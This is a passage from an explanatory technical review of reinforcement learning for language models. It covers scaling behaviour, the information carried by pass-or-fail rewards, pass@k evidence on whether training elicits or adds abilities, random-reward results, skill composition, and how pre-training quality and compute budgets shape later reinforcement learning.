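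Large groups helped on the easier problems by making the model more consistent, so that more of its repeated attempts succeeded. On the harder problems, they were more likely to include rare successes, and the model came to solve more problems at least once. Khatri and colleagues had seen little effect from the number of attempts per problem, but they varied it only between 8 and 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

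All three studies used mathematics problems with single answers. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, rather than language models, to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because game points don't rise smoothly with skill, so they compared pairs of trained agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, and computed Elo ratings, as in chess.

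The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about 224 points in Craftax, enough for the agent trained with more compute to win 78% of the time. Fits from small runs predicted ratings well at up to a hundred times the compute. Whether progress looks steady thus depends partly on the measure. A language model that goes from 98% to 99% on a benchmark seems to have plateaued, even though it makes half as many errors.

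Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment. In Craftax, the best network size for a given budget generally grew with the budget, but not always. They connect this to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task slows learning on the others. An agent produces its own training data, so a skill it hasn't started to learn may hardly appear there.

### Do Beam and MAI-Thinking-1 contradict the ceiling?

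Reflection AI reports that Beam's scores kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute, "with no sign of a plateau". Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1's progress as log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of compute added about the same number of points. It shows these gains on the 2025 AIME exam, a hard set of recent programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs.

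An S-shaped curve looks like a straight line around its midpoint. In the worked example, the pass rate rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, from 0.29 at 300 GPU-hours to 0.50 at 3,000. The next tenfold increase raises it to 0.59, and the one after that to 0.60. A developer who stopped at 3,000 GPU-hours would have seen no sign of the plateau.

Khatri's formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and both companies changed these during training. Reflection AI changed Beam's mixture of tasks five times. Beam scored 35% on the software benchmark DeepSWE 79% of the way through the run. Reflection AI then added harder software tasks at the 83% mark, and the final score was 41%. Scores on software benchmarks did stay level for about a quarter of the run, when the company trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming.

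Microsoft raised its limit on the length of attempts in stages and moved the run onto newer pre-trained models. In Khatri's experiments, longer attempts and a stronger starting model both raised the performance ceiling. A long period of improvement could therefore consist of several S-shaped curves, with the developer raising the ceiling each time progress slowed.

The findings are compatible, but they support different expectations. Khatri's results suggest that adding compute to an unchanged recipe brings rapidly shrinking gains. The two large runs suggest that developers can keep scores rising if they supply harder tasks and longer attempts along with the compute. Neither run rules out a ceiling, because testing for one would require holding the model and tasks fixed. Some benchmarks also leave little room for further gains. MAI-Thinking-1 finished at 97% on the 2025 AIME, so a log-linear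 climb there cannot continue much longer.

Some of the improvement comes from longer answers, which users pay for every time they run the model. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on competitive programming. As training progressed, the model wrote more, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. The researchers treat this as a pattern in their setup, not a general law.

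Answer length does not explain all of Beam's gains. On DeepSWE, the model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned model it started from when their answers were about the same length, and it could match that model's scores with fewer tokens. It could also make good use of larger token budgets than the earlier model could. Beam's training penalized length, which may be why it learned to use tokens more efficiently.

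### How much can one pass or fail teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, contrasts this spending with the growth of pre-training before 2024, when OpenAI increased its pre-training compute a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He argues that reinforcement learning gets far less information from each unit of compute than pre-training does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Thinking Machines Lab have made versions of this argument too.

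One can measure the information in a result by how uncertain the result was beforehand. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, a pass or fail carries on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is exactly 1 bit. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is only 0.08. A success at 1% is very informative (6.6 bits), but it is rare, and the 99 failures for every success tell the trainer almost nothing it didn't expect.

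In pre-training, every token carries information, and a token the model gave a 25% probability carries 2 bits. If that were the average, a text of 10,000 tokens would carry 20,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for an attempt of the same length carries at most one. On the same assumption, Beam's pre-training text held about 6 terabytes of information. Pass-or-fail rewards for its 100 million reinforcement learning attempts would hold at most 12.5 megabytes. Those attempts took more than 10,000 GPUs four weeks.

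Reinforcement learning needs more compute for each bit of information as tasks get longer, because an attempt that takes six hours still ends in a single pass or fail.

One reply is that many of the bits in a text record details that have no bearing on whether a model can do a task, such as which of two synonyms the author chose. Some bits are pure chance, so no model could learn to predict them. A reward's single bit records whether the attempt achieved what the developer wanted. The comparison of terabytes with megabytes therefore exaggerates the difference in useful information, though it is hard to say by how much.

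A few bits of information can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies that a model already knows takes only about 10 bits. The correctness rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most 0.7 megabytes of information, yet its accuracy on the AIME exam rose fivefold.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Microsoft's filter kept problems with success rates between 10% and 80%, where each attempt provides at least 0.47 bits, about six times as much as at a 1% success rate. Filtering doesn't shorten the attempts, though. On-policy distillation extracts even more information by scoring every token, but it requires a good teacher.

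The one-bit limit is also too strict for tasks with tools. Suppose a model finds a password in a file, types it in and passes the task. Training then makes the model more likely to type that password. The reward was one bit, but the update also carries information from the file. In a mathematics problem without tools, the model writes the whole attempt itself, so this exception doesn't apply.

The inefficiency argument is strongest for facts. A sentence in the pre-training text can state someone's birthday, whereas a model that guessed at random and learned only whether it was right would need 365 attempts on average to hit the correct date. Outcome rewards are a very inefficient way to teach a model facts it has never seen, but they are much more efficient at getting it to use what it has already learned.

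### Does imitation still do most of the work?

Contributors to the LessWrong forum have debated whether imitation remains the main source of these models' abilities. The compute shares cannot settle this, because they don't measure how much ability each stage adds. Imitation supplies nearly all the training information as measured in bits, but reinforcement learning accounts for most of R1-Zero's final score on the AIME exam. MAI-Thinking-1 is further evidence for reinforcement learning, since it learned to reason at length without any worked chains of thought to copy.

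The question may have no single answer, because the contributions of pre-training and reinforcement learning don't simply add up. A network with no pre-training would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from, however long the run. Scout's results also suggest that a stronger starting model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. Developers can more usefully ask how much the final score would change if they moved some compute from one stage to the other, and researchers have begun to fit scaling laws that include both stages.

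## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out ones already there?

When a benchmark score rises, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers call the second kind of gain elicitation. OpenAI described InstructGPT in similar terms, and since early 2025 researchers have argued about whether the description also fits training on checkable rewards. If reinforcement learning only elicits, it stops improving a model once the model reliably solves everything its base model could solve occasionally. Further progress then requires a better base model.

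### What pass@k measures

The usual way to tell the two apart is to give the base model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and a second problem 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The table gives the average over the two problems.

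| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more accurate, but it can no longer solve one of the two problems. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, while the base model is better for someone with a program that can check hundreds of answers.

Pass@k can mislead in two ways. If training had cut the success rate on the second problem to 0.1% instead of zero, all 256 attempts would still fail about 77% of the time, so the ability would usually appear lost. Pass@256 is also almost the same for a success rate of 2% as for one of 90%, although the difference matters a great deal in use.

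### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus a Llama model with 8 billion. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models they were trained from overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME exam, reinforcement learning gave an early lead of nearly 30 points, but it disappeared with enough attempts.

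The trained models rarely solved anything new. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own most likely ones, though Yue and colleagues tested this on only two problems.

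They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

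Rare correct solutions may disappear because small groups of attempts seldom include them, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. It proposes keeping the trained model's probabilities close to the base model's on those problems and training normally on the rest. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

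Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning discovered strategies that nobody had taught them. Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models might not do the same. First, there are far more possible responses than Go moves, so training relies on the base model to propose sensible ones. Second, a response unlike anything the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

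By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the base model however many attempts each had. This shows that a small model can acquire new ways of reasoning from a stronger one. It does not settle where R1 got them, since R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning.

### Lucky answers and short runs

A high pass@k may include answers that a model reached by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On grade-school mathematics, the base model solved 25 such problems and produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. On a version of the AIME exam without easily guessed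 problems, it did so for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case.

One of the solutions they print as correct shows how hard this judgement can be. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model chooses the right formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it gives the correct answer, 73. The base models also caught up in programming, where luck is a less likely explanation because a program has to pass every test.

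The evidence that training shrinks the range of solvable problems is weaker than the evidence that it fails to expand it. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same competition problems. On the 821 test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and three algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher.

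Most of the decline came later in training, when the model may have been overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the others. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through all 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450. The run was also small, with about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero and roughly 100 million for Beam.

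### One problem, or random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might need very little information to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated to fill every batch. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one.

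Another problem that worked well as the only training example asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The base model had little to learn from it, because it usually got every step right except the final cube root. The answer key listed 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7, which the base model already produced in 58% of attempts. A model trained on this problem learned to give the listed answer within 100 training steps, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising slowly for more than a thousand steps.

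Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, both from training on some single problems and from training on the full set, to the model learning the expected answer format. They raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points without rewarding correct answers, just by training the model to produce more varied text. Training on some problems, including the one about the sail, brought gains beyond better formatting.

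In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers and 29.1 points when they rewarded correct ones. But random and other uninformative rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Their explanation starts with the Qwen models' tendency to reason by writing computer code, which the models cannot run. Solutions that used code were correct more often, and the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards. GRPO's clipping tends to make likely tokens more likely even when rewards are random, which fits the fall in entropy that Park and colleagues found. Training can therefore make a common, useful habit more frequent even when the rewards carry no information about which answers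 are right.

The Qwen models' training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME exam. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

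Leaked test problems may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found such gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change entropy.

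In a more controlled experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same saved attempts with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pre-training and the other from shortly after mid-training began. The outcomes differed, so they must have depended partly on what each model had already learned, and not only on which attempts got rewards.

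These results weaken any claim that reinforcement learning adds new abilities if the claim is based on Qwen2.5 and an old benchmark. Correct rewards still worked better than random ones and helped models that random rewards did not, so the results don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary.

### How much is formatting?

Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from testing the base model badly. A base model may reach the right answer but present it in a form that the grading program cannot read. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format, which wraps each request in markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models. Using that lower accuracy as the baseline exaggerates the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat few-shot prompting,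 which adds a few worked examples to the prompt without training the model.

Du, Tang and colleagues made that comparison in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026). On grade-school problems, few-shot prompting raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, prompting raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Prompting alone therefore produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easy problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

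They also examined a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A short training run strengthened a small number of features, mostly for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. They then artificially strengthened those features in the model as it was before that run.

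| Measure | Untrained | Features strengthened | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The short run thus mostly taught the model how to format its answers. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, reached 40.8%, which suggests some improvement in reasoning too. Because formatting improved first, a study that stops training early will measure little other improvement.

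In another test, they found 29 grade-school problems that a math version of the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is good evidence of elicitation on those problems, but it is little evidence about harder ones. "Wrong before training" meant only that the answer was wrong when the model always chose its most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts, so the test could hardly have revealed a new ability.

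### Longer runs and larger groups

Researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier runs had been too short. Using a method they called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. They raised the upper clipping limit to keep answers varied, and they periodically reset the reference model so that the KL penalty would not hold the policy near its starting point. The clearest gains over the starting model came on tasks it had been poor at, such as puzzles built from letters in a grid.

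ProRL's progress levelled off at about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted from that point and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem, 191 steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

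NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the scores reached 63.66, 56.64 and 63.40 after 419 steps and 394 hours.

The theory behind BroRL concerns correct options that do not appear in a group of sampled attempts. An update raises the probability of sampled successes and lowers that of sampled failures. Since all probabilities must add up to one, the probabilities of unsampled options also shift, and a correct option can become less likely. A solution with a probability of 2% is missing from 72% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only about 0.003% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, very large groups eliminated these losses.

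This analysis covers a single update to the choice of one token, which is much simpler than training on whole solutions. But it fits other evidence that the losses depend on how developers set up the training. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group from 8 to 32 attempts slightly improved pass@k, although the base model still scored higher once k was large enough. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped models solve more of the hardest problems at least once.

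BroRL provides stronger evidence that developers can get past a plateau than that they can create new abilities. At equal compute, its average advantage over continued ProRL training was only a third of a percentage point. The comparison measured accuracy with one attempt, so it cannot show whether the model solved problems that had been out of reach. Neither method made steady progress on a few benchmarks, and Liu, Lu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some hard problems.

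### From no successes to nearly all

A stronger test starts with problems that a model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical task is to accept every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the pre-training text.

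The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. It solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, so reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. They first rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost none passing every test. The researchers next switched to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the finished model solved the whole test set.

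They call this jump grokking, which means sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress. The number of attempts makes the wait less mysterious. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would have given the model several hundred correct programs to learn from.

The model also learned the task without partial credit, after practising on simpler puzzles and then on a related type that involved recognising colour patterns. Practice on a different type of similar difficulty, which treated the colours as binary numbers, did not help. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never solved a single one, even with partial credit.

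This experiment refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model to solve problems it could not already solve in a realistic number of attempts. It also supports part of Yue and colleagues' explanation, because a pass-or-fail reward alone produced no improvement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that training on such problems needs some outside structure before rewards become informative. In the factory puzzles, people supplied that structure as partial credit or a well-chosen sequence of tasks.

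The new skills transferred unevenly. In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After training on features such as gravity or a moving container separately, it solved 60–70% of tasks that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the tasks that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly.

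### Combining known skills

The bouncing-ball result suggests a middle position, in which reinforcement learning builds new skills out of old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including pairs it had not seen together. It could then handle chains of more than two functions, although it had not trained on chains that long. The skill of combining steps also carried over to a different task whose individual steps the model already knew.

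Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results. Neither did reinforcement learning on single functions, according to Yuan and colleagues. They argue that pass@k makes reinforcement learning look like mere elicitation only on tasks where the base model already does well.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this account with a small model whose entire pre-training data was known. Pre-training covered simple rules for rewriting symbols, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts helped at first but levelled off sooner than reinforcement learning did.

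Other experiments set limits on how far models can combine skills:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often failed on problems that required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
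- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained model handled more numbers than it had practised with and found solutions with new structures, but some structures remained difficult.

*Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work. A difference in the difficulty of the training tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model could start on tasks with two steps, while the tasks in *Select and Improve* had at least three. If a model that had never chained problems failed all of these longer tasks, it would have had no successes to learn from.

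*OMEGA* is easier to reconcile with the positive results because its models practised the skills only in isolation. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, against 40% for one trained on single problems. With 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helped less with the combined tasks. It recommends that developers favour tasks with several dependent steps over isolated drills.

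### Is one success in 10,000 attempts an ability?

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text. With unlimited attempts, it would write a correct solution to any problem that has one, and so would a program that picked tokens at random. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Their argument weakens as the number of attempts grows.

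Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. It then has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. If a program can check the answers, repeated sampling is a slow but workable way to get a solution. Without a checker, the user has no reliable way to pick out a correct answer from thousands of wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer would almost certainly give a wrong one. For that user, training that raises the success rate to 90% gives the model an ability it did not have in practice.

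The distinction is even harder to draw for long tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the base model makes the right choice at each step half the time. It completes the task about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model completes the task 74% of the time. Someone looking at single steps would call this elicitation, because the base model could already do each one. But pass@k on the whole task would show a new ability at any practical number of attempts.

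This view reconciles much of the evidence. Du and colleagues' 29 problems and most of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks are tasks that the base model solves fairly often, and training mainly makes it more reliable on them. The factory puzzles and the chained functions require combinations that the starting model almost never produces, and the gains there are too large to describe as better sampling of complete solutions. In each case, knowledge of the parts carried over. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning producing a skill without usable parts to build on.

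The remaining disagreement is about how often ordinary training creates such combinations. Sun and colleagues built a family of 742 closely related puzzles and devoted a whole training run to it. In a mixed set of a million tasks, a model may meet any one hard problem too rarely to benefit from an occasional success, and even if it did benefit, an average score would not show it. Sun and colleagues recommend identifying the problems a strong model never solves before training and reporting progress on those separately. Most comparisons so far involve models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A large run that followed this advice and used problems newer than the model's training text would therefore be much better evidence than another pass@k curve on MATH-500.

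## What must pre-training supply first?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Even the model that Sun and colleagues trained on factory puzzles, which at first solved none of them completely, could already write programs that passed some of the tests. A network with random parameters can't do that, because picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Pre-training has to make useful attempts common enough to appear in a sample. Developers therefore need to know how much pre-training is enough and what text to use.

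### Why loss can mislead

A base model with a lower cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of quality, is not always a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose there are five problems, each with one good solution. Model A gives that solution a probability of 5% on every problem. Model B gives it 90% on four of the problems and one in a million on the fifth. Model B has the lower average loss, 2.85 nats against 3.00. But with 100 attempts per problem, model A solves over 99% of the problems on average, while model B solves only 80%. Reinforcement learning on model B would almost never sample a correct solution to the fifth problem, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce there.

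What model B lacks is coverage, meaning enough probability on good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model with a distribution π that produces good responses:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response drawn from π, and $\hat\pi$ is the base model. The formula gives the share of good responses that the base model is at least *N* times less likely to produce than π is, so a lower number is better. In the example, π always gives the one good solution. With *N* = 100, the result is 0 for model A, whose solutions are 20 times rarer than π's, and 0.2 for model B.

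Chen and colleagues prove that low values of this measure are necessary and sufficient for best-of-*N* sampling to succeed, where the model makes *N* attempts and a checker picks the best. They also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and tested them at many points in training. The KL divergence from the data, which is the part of the loss a better model could remove, fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

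Long responses make loss even harder to interpret. The KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A bound based on KL divergence alone would then require about *e*¹⁰⁰ attempts to get within 10 percentage points of the best possible success rate. In the graph task, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage at the end of training did not depend on length, and best-of-*N* sampling worked.

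The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* is that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it lowers the loss, even though coverage is not part of the training objective. The proof assumes that the training text contains good responses with reasonable probability, and that some model in the class matches the text's distribution exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues doubted that the second assumption holds for real language models. In practice, nobody can calculate coverage directly, because the true distribution of the text is unknown. *The Coverage Principle* offers substitutes, such as a tournament that compares saved versions of a model with one another.

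The proof covers repeated sampling, and extending it to reinforcement learning is an informed guess. Methods such as GRPO probably need some form of coverage too, since a group of samples without a success provides no training signal, but they can also build on partial successes that best-of-*N* sampling would not use.

### A law for both stages

Testing how pre-training affects reinforcement learning requires many runs of both, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pre-trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They encoded each move as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

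The researchers then trained the networks to reason before moving. For each puzzle, they sampled several continuations from a pre-trained network, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote the tree out as a sequence of moves. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the networks to write such a tree and then choose the best line. Finally, they trained the networks on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

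Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the share of test puzzles that a network solved in one attempt followed

$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *T* the number of pre-training tokens, and *L* the pre-training loss on games held back from training. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the success rate at that reference amount, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

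Pre-training affects both terms. Networks with lower loss had higher success rates after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest amounts of reinforcement learning, the ranking by loss matched the ranking by success almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). Networks pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster, while network size had a weaker effect on speed.

Suppose one network solves 30% of puzzles after a reference amount of reinforcement learning and gains 4 points with each tenfold increase, while one with better pre-training solves 40% and gains 6. After one tenfold increase, they solve 34% and 46%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, so reinforcement learning doesn't make up for the weaker pre-training.

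Loss predicted success much better here than in the graph task. This may be because Shen and colleagues predicted success with a single attempt, whereas coverage had its clearest advantage when models made many attempts. In chess, too, loss predicted success less well when models made several attempts.

### Dividing the budget

Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They took networks of the same size from different points in pre-training and used the rest of the budget for reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was best to spend nearly everything on pre-training. As budgets grew, further pre-training brought smaller gains, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the network with 20 million parameters.

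They then combined their formula with the Chinchilla law, which predicts pre-training loss from a model's size and its number of training tokens, to estimate the results of runs they had not carried out, with up to 2 billion parameters and 10²¹ operations. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter network became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter network did. The best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to the number the Chinchilla law gives without reinforcement learning.

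These shares apply when the goal is one good answer. When the networks had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pre-training was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also raised the probability of some wrong moves.

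The percentages are a poor guide to a frontier budget. Beam's pre-training alone took over 3,000 times as many operations as the largest budget in the estimates. The formula also approximates the early part of Khatri's S-shaped curve with a straight line, so it fails once gains begin to level off. It already failed on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest networks were near the top of the scale and their measured rate of improvement was too low. Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, so their 28% is not comparable with Beam's share of GPU-hours.

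The dependence on pre-training may hold more generally than the percentages do. Shen and colleagues also pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, versions with lower loss again did better, and those with more pre-training again improved faster. The experiment used only one model size, so it could not test the split.

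### How early can reinforcement learning begin?

The chess networks gained little from reinforcement learning that began too early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues looked for the point in a language model's pre-training when reinforcement learning starts to help. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved versions along the way. From each version they trained one model with reinforcement learning alone, one with SFT on written solutions, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

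Reinforcement learning could work on grade-school problems after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, about a fifth of what the Chinchilla law recommends for a model of that size. In the best of four runs that differed only in their random settings, it raised accuracy from about 2% to 18%, but some of the other runs did not improve at all. The runs' training rewards were almost identical, so the unsuccessful ones had apparently learned superficial patterns that earned reward on the training problems but did not work on other problems.

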